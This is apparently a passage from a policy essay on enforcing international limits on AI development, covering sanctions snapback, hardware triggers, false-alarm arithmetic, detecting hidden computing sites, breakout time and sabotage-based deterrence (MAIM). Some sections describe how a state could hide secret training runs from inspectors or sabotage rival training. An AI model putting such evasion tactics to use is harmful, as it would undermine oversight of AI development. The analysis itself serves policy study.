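A more recent trigger did apply to a state that had accepted limits. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new Security Council resolution.

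Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted that July, solved this by making the return of sanctions the default. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions, or the old sanctions would return. Under this mechanism, which became known as snapback, one permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and nobody could veto their return. If no member proposed the resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to propose it.

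Snapback therefore made sanctions relief expire 30 days after a complaint unless the Council renewed it. Nobody could veto this, but states could disagree about who had the right to complain. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. The Trump administration tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, but this had no effect. Most of the Council rejected the notice, arguing that a state that had left the deal could no longer use its provisions.

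Britain, France and Germany had that right but did not use it for years. In January 2020 they opened the deal's dispute procedure without taking the matter to the Security Council. Meanwhile, Iran enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. The Europeans evidently preferred a badly damaged deal to none, much as the victim in the running example prefers to let a breach pass.

The three European governments finally had to decide whether to use snapback before it expired on October 18, 2025. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, and Iran had then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The Europeans offered to extend the deadline by up to six months if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They gave notice on August 28.

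Only the Council could now stop the process, and Britain, France or the United States could veto any attempt. On September 19 a resolution to continue the relief received four of the nine votes it needed. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four. The sanctions returned on the evening of September 27, New York time.

It is hard to say how much snapback deterred Iran. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran kept to the main limits until 2019, but during those years it also had the deal's benefits to protect. Once American sanctions had taken away much of its trade, it had less to lose from UN sanctions. The threat won a partial concession near the end, when Iran and the inspectorate agreed in Cairo on September 9, 2025, on terms for resuming inspections. The Europeans did not think this was enough.

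Iran, Russia and China all declared the return of the UN sanctions invalid. The European Union restored its own sanctions within two days, while Russia and China refused to enforce the UN's. The trigger had changed the law automatically, but each government still decided whether to act on the change. Iran recalled its ambassadors from the three European capitals and ended the Cairo arrangement in November.

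Iran had stated in the text of the 2015 deal that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own promises. The Europeans were therefore threatening both a definite economic penalty and some chance that Iran would abandon all restraint. A party that cheated on an AI agreement might likewise fear what its rival would do after the first punishment more than the punishment itself.

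### What could be built for AI

The treaty powers and the Security Council both prevented others from vetoing a trigger, but some government still had to set it off. In principle, computer hardware could do this without any government acting. But published proposals for AI hardware controls mostly aim to stop development, and a trigger that restarts a race would have to lift the limits on it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) brings together eleven mechanisms for a "Compute Pause Button". One is a limit, built into the chips, on the number of calculations in a training run. Another is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. Hardware could also automatically shut down a large cluster of chips if the cluster exceeded a threshold. The mechanisms are meant to make dangerous training runs technically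 infeasible as well as illegal. The paper acknowledges that some of them, particularly those that require changes to hardware, are not ready for use.

A written if-then commitment, such as Anthropic's original pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, normally leads to restraint too. Holden Karnofsky's main example, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, is a promise about models that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Because tests are imprecise, he suggests acting when a model comes close to this capability.

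Some of these mechanisms could be reversed to allow AI development to resume. The third column of this table is inference, since neither Karnofsky nor Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using them this way.

| Mechanism | What it does as proposed | How it might release a race | Who could bypass the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring chip licence | Stops the chip when the licence runs out | A cap on the chip expires unless inspectors keep renewing it | The victim, by leaving the extra capacity unused |
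| Automatic shutdown | Switches off clusters above a threshold | The shutdown system stops working after a breach | The victim, in the same way |
| Shared control of computing power | Lets large clusters run only with authorisation | Each state regains sole control of its chips after a breach | The victim, by continuing to ask for authorisation |
| If-then commitment | Requires safeguards or a pause | A rival's breach raises or ends the cap | Whoever decides whether a breach has occurred |

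Two states could fit their chips with caps that hold only while a joint inspectorate keeps sending signed confirmations that both are complying. After a breach, the confirmations would stop and the caps would lift. The trigger could also be random. Cryptographers have known since the early 1980s how two parties who distrust each other can flip a fair coin at a distance, so the chips could have a one-in-ten chance of lifting their caps after each breach, and neither side could rig the result.

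Uncapping chips after the draw does not restart the race by itself, because somebody still has to start a training run. Schelling's box, by contrast, provokes a war whether its owner wants one or not. The victim's government could order its laboratories to leave the extra capacity unused, and it would want to, because after the breach it is in too weak a position to gain from a race.

Inspectors would not help protect a mechanism that releases development when one state cheats, because the victim would have a reason to disable it and the cheating state would welcome that. Inspectors are more useful when a mechanism stops development, since the state that wants to cheat has a reason to tamper with it and the other side's inspectors have a reason to look for the damage. A device that releases development would also be in a building that one of the two governments controls, and a state that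 makes its own chips could leave this kind of mechanism out of some of them from the start.

The release would be harder to reverse if it freed private companies. Suppose a domestic law imposed the cap but let it lapse 90 days after inspectors confirmed a foreign breach. The government would then have to pass a new law to keep restraining its companies, which would already be preparing to race. A fixed legal date for the cap to end might make competition between them more likely to start a race. This is also an inference, and it depends on lawmakers being slow or divided, since 90 days would be plenty of time if they all wanted to save the agreement.

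Officials can also avoid a legal trigger by declining to find that its conditions have been met. American law, for example, restricts aid to governments that take power in a military coup. After Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the Obama administration declined to determine whether a coup had occurred, which left it free to continue aid. Lawmakers could prevent this by letting foreign inspectors make the finding, but few governments would let outsiders decide when their laws expire.

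A commitment to publish information would be harder to undo. Both states might deposit their best training methods with a third party, which would release them publicly if either broke the agreement. Neither could then take the methods back, and both would face faster competitors whatever they agreed afterward. Of the possibilities considered here, this comes closest to Schelling's box, but it would also give the methods to countries and groups outside the agreement.

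A graded commitment would be easier to carry out, because the victim would be more willing to take a small step than to start a full race. It might promise that its own cap would rise by whatever amount its rival exceeded the limit, somewhat as the naval powers moved from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. OpenAI's clause allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor behaves carelessly is similar, although it permits the change without requiring it. But a small step would also worry the cheat less, unless it seemed likely to lead to further steps that neither side intended.

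### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

Removing a person from the decision helps only if the other side believes it has happened. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with nuclear threats. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. President Vladimir Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

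In one version of the scenario, Putin orders the military to be ready but keeps the final decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO's attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the arrangement. The researchers asked people how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and whether they would support Britain taking part.

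They ran the experiment three times:

| Sample | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant |
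| 117 British Members of Parliament (MPs), October 2024 | No significant difference: about 39% in both cases | About 9 points lower with automation |

In the first study, respondents read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed this sentence from the later versions because a real system might allow a human override. Removing it made the contrast weaker and probably more realistic. Each member of the public saw one of the two versions, while each MP saw both in random order, which helps detect a difference in a small group.

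The results for MPs matter most for policy. Oddly, automation made the MPs less willing to cross the line without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, and may have backed down to avoid the worst case. They also suggest that an unprecedented automated threat might give politicians a better excuse for retreating. If so, an AI trigger might help a government abandon a forbidden project without looking weak, even if the government did not quite believe in the trigger.

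*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also includes a vaguer threat, in which Putin warns NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after this warning, 38.5% after an explicit threat under human control and 39.1% after an automated one. Their average opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale, rose from 2.5 to 2.8 when Putin made the threat explicit, and to 3.0 when he automated it. Making the threat explicit therefore had more effect than automating it, which suggests spelling out the consequences of breaching an AI agreement before investing in elaborate hardware.

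In the first study, automation also raised the public's estimate of the risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. The MPs saw no significant difference in this risk. Fear of an accident can put pressure on an opponent, but only if backing down would make an accident less likely.

In the first study, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported crossing the line whichever version they read, even though most of those who read an explicit threat thought that Russia would probably carry it out. In the running example, by contrast, a chance just above 10% deters the cheat. The survey cannot show that real leaders would accept such high risks, because the respondents faced no danger and Britain was bound by treaty to help defend Estonia. But it should make us cautious about assuming that a small, carefully calculated chance of disaster will be enough to deter cheating.

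The experiments also differed slightly from Schelling's box because Putin threatens a certain launch, not a random one. The results therefore concern the removal of human choice and provide little evidence about how the odds of a launch matter. The respondents also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system's existence. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest" and acknowledge that proving such a system exists would be extremely difficult. A state would be unlikely to show its rival the program's source code, for fear of revealing a weakness, and it could gain some of the same leverage by bluffing.

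Parties to an AI agreement might have an easier time, since they could design the trigger together and both inspect it. Each would then know that it existed, how it worked, and how the other could switch it off.

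## False alarms and the yearly risk of collapse

Two governments could design a trigger together, inspect it, and still have it go off by mistake. A false alarm is a signal of cheating when both sides are complying. If false alarms can restart the race, even a state that keeps all its promises faces some risk of disaster every year the agreement lasts.

### The driver and the hitchhiker

Schelling imagined a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe the threat until the car speeds up, but then they may crash before he has time to understand and obey. The driver can make the threat believable only by starting to carry it out, so he has to choose a speed whose risk he can accept for the first few seconds.

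A watchdog is dangerous for longer than the car, and one fierce enough to frighten burglars may also bite people who are only walking past. An automatic trigger in an AI restraint agreement would be more like the dog, because it would be in place every year, and in most years the rival it guarded against would presumably be complying.

Schelling assumed that the two dangers rise together. Let π again be the chance that a breach brings a race, and suppose that a complying rival faces a chance of aπ, so that a is the ratio of false triggering to true triggering. If we set aside threats that fail for other reasons, the state making the threat gets 1 when the limits hold and loses Y when the trigger goes off by mistake. On average it can expect:

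(1 − aπ) × 1 − aπ × Y = 1 − aπ(1 + Y)

This is above 0, the value of making no threat, only when π is below 1/(a(1 + Y)). To deter, π still has to be above 1/(1 + X). Both conditions can hold only if:

a < (1 + X)/(1 + Y)

In the running example, where X is 9 and Y is 20, the limit on a is 10/21, or about 0.48, so false triggering must be less than about half as likely as true triggering. If a is 0.2, the threat is worth making for any π between 10% and about 24%. If a is 0.6, the maximum π drops to about 8%, which is below the 10% needed for deterrence.

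The real limit is stricter, because Schelling kept the same floor as before. When complying can also end in a race, complying is worth less, and a state has less reason to do it. It now compares an average of 1 − π(1 + X) from cheating with −aπX from complying, so the threat deters only if:

π > 1/(1 + X(1 − a))

With *a* at 0.2, the floor rises from 10% to about 12%, and the largest workable value of *a* falls from 0.48 to one third. If *a* is 1, a race is just as likely whether or not the state cheats, so no threat can deter cheating.

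### The risk in each year

Negotiators would want to know how likely the agreement is to collapse by accident over its lifetime. Suppose a breach raises an alarm with probability d, a year in which both sides comply produces a false alarm with probability f, and any alarm restarts the race with probability q. To use invented numbers, let d be 0.5 and f be 0.1.

A breach then leads to a race with probability dq. For the simple 10% floor, q must be just over 20%. A year of full compliance leads to a race with probability fq, which is about 2%. Over ten such years, the chance of at least one accidental race is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

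Better detection makes the agreement safer even if false alarms are just as common, because each alarm can then carry a smaller risk:

| Chance that a breach raises an alarm | Chance of a race each alarm must carry | Accidental risk per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | None is high enough | – | – |
| 20% | Just over 50% | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | Just over 20% | 2% | 18% |
| 80% | Just over 12.5% | About 1.3% | 12% |

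In the first row, even a certain race after every alarm would leave the cheat with less than a 10% chance of suffering one. More generally, if d is below 1/(1 + X), no q works. Where the threat does work, the lowest yearly risk is f/d divided by 1 + X. The ratio f/d is Schelling's a, so halving the false alarms helps as much as doubling the detections. (Allowing for the danger to a complying rival raises the 18% to about 22%.)

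Whether an 18% risk is too high depends on the alternative. Two governments that would otherwise start racing tomorrow may gladly accept an 82% chance of ten years without a collapse. In the running example, the alternative is that the victim tolerates a breach, which is much less bad than a race. The victim still gains from the threat at a 2% yearly risk, since 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58, but the margin is smaller than it appears from this calculation.

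Y has to include the value of the years of restraint that would have followed, because a false alarm destroys an agreement that was working, while a real breach may destroy one that was already failing. If the state making the threat expected ten more years of restraint, each worth 1, Y would be about 30 instead of 20, and Schelling's limit on a would fall from 0.48 to 0.32.

Threats can also fail, as they did one time in five in the earlier example. A state that faces both false alarms and failed threats has an expected payoff of (1 − P)(1 − aπ(1 + Y)) − PπY. With P and a both at 0.2 and Y at 20, this is positive only if π is below about 11%, but the stricter floor requires π to be at least about 12%, so no threat of a race is worth making. Raising d to 0.8 reopens a narrow range of workable values for π, between about 11% and 13%, but also raising Y to 30 closes it again.

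The gap would reopen if the rival also valued the lost years. If that raised X from 9 to 19, the floor would fall below 6%. The risk of accidental collapse is therefore more tolerable when both governments would lose a lot from it than when one of them is only waiting for a chance to break out.

### Hiding among false alarms

A known rate of false alarms also lets a cheat claim that a real alarm was false. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating in any given year. With the first set of numbers, real breaches raise an alarm in 5% of years and errors raise one in 9%, so about 64% of alarms are false. If the threat works better and only 2% of years involve cheating, about 91% of alarms are false, and if the threat deterred all cheating, every alarm would be false.

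After twenty years without a proven breach, a government would find it hard to explain why it was wrecking the agreement over another odd reading. The cheat could deny the breach, offer an innocent explanation, and point to recent false alarms. Denials would not affect an automatic trigger, but they might well sway the people who decide whether a reading counts as an alarm.

A patient cheat could cause false alarms on purpose. It might run heaters day and night in an empty warehouse, wait for the inspectors, and complain when they found nothing. If this doubled f to 0.2, the accidental risk would double to 4% a year, or about 34% over ten years. The victim might then ask for a less sensitive trigger. The cheat would share the extra risk in the meantime, so the tactic suits a state that isn't very worried about a race.

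### How well inspectors could find secret AI development

Nobody has measured d or f for AI, since there is no agreement to cheat on, but research on verification suggests that detection would depend heavily on the size of a secret project.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and asked at what point each kind of enforcement would stop working as dangerous AI needed less computing power. They expect inspectors to cope with chips in known data centres, and with new chips because so few companies can make them. Enforcement would fail first at finding chips that a state already has and hides.

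They measure data centres in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four that drew less. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container.

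These estimates are for sites that nobody is trying to disguise. If a state concealed its work, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Records of chip sales would narrow the search, but not enough to rule one out. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million could remain unaccounted for even after further work.

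A data center's electricity use is harder to hide than its building. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers a secret training run of 10²⁷ calculations that has to finish within two years. It would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. If that power use could be hidden only within the demand of a customer using at least five times as much, about fifty industrial sites in the United States would be large enough, and inspectors could visit them all.

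The cheat would therefore do better to split the run among hundreds of small sites that exchange their results from time to time. The smallest group that Parshall studies has 16 H100s, the most that one draft treaty would let anyone keep unregistered. It uses about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as twenty American households, whereas most businesses use far less power at night than during the day.

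Steady electricity use is a good clue to a computing site, but it also produces false leads. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, six had a profile nearly as flat as a computing site's. In a nationally representative model, only about 7.5 of 492,000 buildings did. At the first rate, inspectors would have about 3,700 innocent places to visit among that many buildings. Under either estimate, a flat profile alone could not serve as a trigger. An alarm would need stronger evidence, such as a site that inspectors had visited and could not explain.

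British Columbia offers some evidence that such searches can succeed. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing power at as many as 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering its lines with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. But BC Hydro wanted to catch the growers, whereas a government hiding its own project could pressure its utility to falsify the readings.

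A cheat could also put its chips behind the meter of a large and willing customer, where grid data alone would not reveal them. Parshall finds that in many cases inspectors could have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years by making about 30,000 visits a year, roughly as many as the American workplace safety agency makes. If the chance of detection is the same each year, that is about 78% a year, close to the more favourable value of d in the table.

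Parshall excludes off-grid power from that figure, but it may matter for a determined state. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that inspectors who found one small site could find evidence linking it to the wider network, and concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. MIRI wrote the draft treaty with the 16-chip limit and wants governments to adopt it, so its confidence deserves some caution. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also points to whistleblowers and to records that follow each chip from owner to owner, which could both work even if the cheat spread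 its chips over many small clusters.

Better training methods would leave inspectors even less to find. They would also make a given amount of hidden computing power more dangerous, so the limits would have to tighten toward the sizes that are hardest for inspectors to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways of checking limits on research and ranks them by an informal judgment of their costs and benefits. That ranking can guide inspectors, but it cannot provide a value of d for the formula.

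### How suspicious is suspicious enough

Governments have argued before about how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

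The parties to an AI agreement would face the same choice in deciding what counts as an alarm. A sensitive standard might catch 80% of breaches and raise a false alarm in 30% of the years when everyone complies. The risk of an accidental race would then be at least 3.75% a year, or about 32% over ten years. A strict standard might catch 30% of breaches and raise a false alarm in 1% of such years. Each alarm would have to carry a 33% chance of a race, but the ten-year risk would be about 3%.

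On these invented numbers the strict standard is much better, although it misses most of the cheating. The ten-year figure does not reflect two drawbacks. The average of 30% may include small breaches that inspectors would almost never catch, and for those d could be below the 10% at which the threat stops working. The victim would also have to accept a one-in-three chance of disaster after each alarm, and would try harder to get out of it.

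More inspection could improve both rates at once, but Daley warns that the access that reassures one side may also show it where the other is vulnerable. Governments therefore restrict access, which leaves some doubt, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand still more access.

### Breakout time

A violator that needs three years to reach its goal gives inspectors many more chances to catch it than one that needs three months. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this idea, known as breakout time. They set limits so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb if it abandoned the agreement.

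Some advocates of a pause want to define limits on AI in the same way. They would set the cap low enough that a skilled and well-funded team would need two or three years to get from permitted systems to dangerous ones. They want that much time partly because nobody can estimate it accurately, and if an estimate of three years turned out to be one, governments could still react. An AI model can also help to build its successor, so progress may speed up as the team gets closer to a dangerous system.

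Suppose that inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing a breach in each year that it continues. They would notice a three-year breach 87.5% of the time, so each alarm would need to carry only an 11.4% chance of a race, and the accidental risk over ten years would be about 11%. They would notice a four-month breach only about 21% of the time, so each alarm would need to carry about a 48% chance of a race, and the accidental risk over ten years would be about 39%.

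A longer breakout time requires a lower cap. The strongest models can already speed up AI research, so companies might even have to delete some of them.

Breakout time would also shrink unless the agreement limited hardware. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind that pause development but keep adding chips. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it cheated two years later, it would need only 5.74 months, even though its models had not improved.

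The less time the follower needs to catch up, the more monitoring the agreement requires, and eventually monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example this happens in month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start. These dates depend on assumed payoffs, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact figures. But the AI Futures Project plan that Gan uses as a test case calls for a five-year pause.

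Gan assumes that a victim that learns of a breach in time will want to resume development, so its threat to do so is believable and needs no element of chance. In the running example, the victim would rather tolerate the breach than resume, so it would face the same shrinking deadline with a weaker threat.

### The Chinese ship

False alarms can come from intelligence reports as well as instruments. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN investigation (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), describes a report that circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

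Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings, and the result looked like any other intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials rechecked the intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

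One of CNN's four anonymous sources said that the episode "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats it as something that could have led to human extinction. That seems too strong. Boarding a cargo ship would have been a serious incident, but leaders in Washington and Beijing would have had several chances to stop it from becoming a war, and officials caught the error before anyone boarded. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so the public account rests on those four sources.

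The way the error spread is more instructive than how close it came to causing a war. The report apparently passed as ordinary evidence because it was in the usual format. The second use of AI made the claim more convincing without testing it, and the military had no single standard for checking AI-generated information. Agencies enforcing an AI restraint agreement would be tempted to use similar tools on satellite images, power records and shipping documents. If several agencies repeated the same chatbot's mistake, a government might treat their reports as independent confirmations.

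The officials also had something to check and time to check it before the boarding, but a trigger that acted on the first report would have gone off.

### Confirmation and delay

The obvious remedy is to require an independent check before an alarm counts. Suppose, with the first set of numbers, that the check confirms 80% of real breaches and 20% of false alarms. The chance that a breach leads to a confirmed alarm falls from 50% to 40%, but the yearly chance of a confirmed false alarm falls from 10% to 2%. To deter breaches as strongly as before, each confirmed alarm must now carry a 25% chance of a race. The risk of an accidental race over ten years still drops from 18% to about 5%.

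The gain depends entirely on the second check being independent. If the second team relied on the same faulty report as the first, it might confirm 80% of the false alarms, and the ten-year risk would still be 18%.

Confirming alarms before responding also makes the best-hidden projects harder to deter. Suppose a small secret site had a 12% chance of raising an alarm. Under the simple floor, the threat of a race would be just enough to deter it if the race were certain to follow an alarm. If a check that confirms 80% of real breaches came first, the chance of a confirmed alarm would fall to 9.6%, and even a guaranteed race would not be enough.

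A larger problem is that people have to confirm each breach, and the victim's officials can always call the evidence inconclusive. If they dismissed three of every four breaches the check had confirmed, the chance of an alarm would fall from 40% to 10%, and the threat would fail even if every remaining alarm were certain to start a race. Inspectors from other countries might dismiss fewer breaches, but the cheat and the victim could both press them to look again.

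Waiting also allows time to clear up false alarms. An accused government can open the suspicious building to inspection, an engineer can find the broken sensor, and a rumour may prove false. But a cheat can use the same weeks to finish its training run, move its chips or copy the trained model, so that it has a longer lead and less to lose by the time the race restarts.

Suppose a six-month inquiry lowers X from 9 to 4. A breach then has to carry a 20% chance of a race instead of 10%, which doubles the risk from each alarm. The delay makes the agreement safer only if it clears up more than half of the false alarms. In Gan's example, two years into a pause, a six-month inquiry would take longer than a cheat would need to catch up.

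The agreement could reduce this drawback by requiring the accused state to switch off the suspected site during the inquiry. This would stop a guilty state from gaining time there, though an innocent state would lose a few months' use of one building. The shutdown wouldn't affect a second site that the inspectors hadn't found.

Delay also gives the two leaders time to cancel the race. They should cancel it after a false alarm, but the victim must be unable to do so after a real violation. If the leaders could cancel whenever both agreed, they would do so in either case, since both would want to. Requiring proof of innocence could distinguish the two cases, but only if innocent states could supply that proof. A government that had kept to the limits might still refuse to let inspectors into the suspected building if it ran secret military work there.

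## Threats of sabotage and the risk of war

A government that discovers a forbidden AI project can tolerate it, race against it, or attack it. Sabotage might stop a training run within hours, and the saboteur would gain if it worked, whereas a race would leave both sides worse off. But an attack on another great power's laboratories could start a war.

### What Mutual Assured AI Malfunction threatens

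In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on the possibility of sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They argue that a state that sees a rival's superintelligence project coming will try to disable it, because the rival could either lose control of the superintelligence and endanger every state, or keep control and dominate the others. On this account, a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

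The left and middle columns of this table give their ladder of possible attacks. The right-hand column is mostly inference.

| Step | Examples | What could get out of hand |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | The target catches the spies, or suspects them of stealing secrets to speed up their own side's AI |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a training run, making chips fail more often | The target mistakes an ordinary fault for an attack |
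| Overt cyberattack | Disabling cooling systems or power plants, deleting code | A power cut spreads to hospitals or military bases |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant | The target can't tell whether the missiles are nuclear |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening unrelated assets | Each side keeps answering the other's last move |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt. A state could bury its data centre, but construction would take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

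Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no treaty, and "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. The paper recommends that states make it safer by agreeing on what each step of the escalation ladder means, building data centres far from cities, and letting inspectors confirm which sites only run consumer services. It also recommends that states promise not to fortify their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. It describes the standoff as unlikely to last for decades.

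### How much of the threat depends on chance

Sabotage is a deliberate and limited act. We can add it to the running example, with invented numbers, to see whether it could deter cheating. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of ending the forbidden project and restoring the limits, which gives the cheat 0 and the victim 1. If the attack fails, the cheat keeps its 1 and the victim gets 0. In a war, each side would lose 50, measured in its own units.

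| Chance that the attack starts a war | What the cheat expects if the victim attacks | What the victim expects from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5% | About 0.15 | About 0.35 |
| 1% | About −0.1 | About 0.1 |
| 2% | About −0.6 | About −0.4 |

If there is no risk of war, the victim gains by attacking, so its threat is believable. But the threat doesn't deter, because at worst the attack leaves the cheat where it would have been if it had complied. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made this objection to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja quote them in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) as writing that halting a project has "essentially the same costs" as losing it to an attack.

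A 1% risk of war is enough to deter the cheat, and the victim would still be willing to carry out the sabotage. At 2%, the victim would rather let the breach pass, so the threat is not believable. With these numbers, the threat works only if the risk is between about 0.8% and 1.2%. If sabotage worked 80% of the time, the range would widen to about 0.4–1.6%. If it worked less than half the time, no level of risk would be both high enough to deter the cheat and low enough for the victim to accept.

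An attack could also deter cheating without any risk of war if it destroyed enough of the cheat's property. If a successful attack also destroyed equipment worth 1, cheating would be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state expecting sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. They also argue that MAIM would be useful against a state that raced anyway, because rivals could reserve their worst threats for the most dangerous methods to push it toward safer ones.

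MAIM is therefore only partly a threat of Schelling's kind. The saboteur chooses to attack, and on the lower steps of the ladder it may expect to get away with it. Chance matters when the cheat fears escalation more than the damage from the attack itself. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly want to reduce the risk of unintended escalation, since they recommend clear ladders and remote sites to prevent it. If they succeeded completely, the threat would depend only on how much damage the sabotage did.

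The risk of escalation also protects the cheating state, which can warn that an attack on its data centres might lead to a war that neither side wants. Pauly and McDermott's point that somebody always has to choose applies here too, because the cheating state would decide whether to fight back. But its government would have far less time to calm down with missiles arriving on its territory than it would in a race between laboratories.

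Negotiation weakens the threat of sabotage less than it weakens the threat to race. A cheat that wants to avoid an attack can offer to shut the project down. If the victim would rather attack than let the breach pass, it has no reason to settle for less, so talks would enforce the limits instead of cancelling the punishment.

Covert sabotage has the opposite weakness, since a state that breaks the limits may not notice it. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which gives saboteurs cover, but a state that blames a bug will fix it and start again. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter states even if nobody can tell who is responsible. That seems right, but a government that expects sabotage may mistake an ordinary equipment failure for it and retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

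### The steps of the argument

Delaney's article *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, republished by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the case for MAIM into three claims. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Delaney estimates the probability of each claim, assuming the ones before it are true. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

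| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | Even a superintelligence might not be able to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon |
| China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models |
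| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | American leaders may think China is bluffing, or refuse to look weak |

Multiplying Delaney's three estimates gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM will hold back AI development. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by the same amount would give 15%. His figures also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. War is most likely in that case, though it might not follow.

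Delaney distinguishes predicting that states will behave this way from recommending that they do. Someone might expect this behavior and still want to prevent it. Whether to recommend MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much safer a slowdown would make AI, and how someone values a future shared with China compared with one that the United States dominates.

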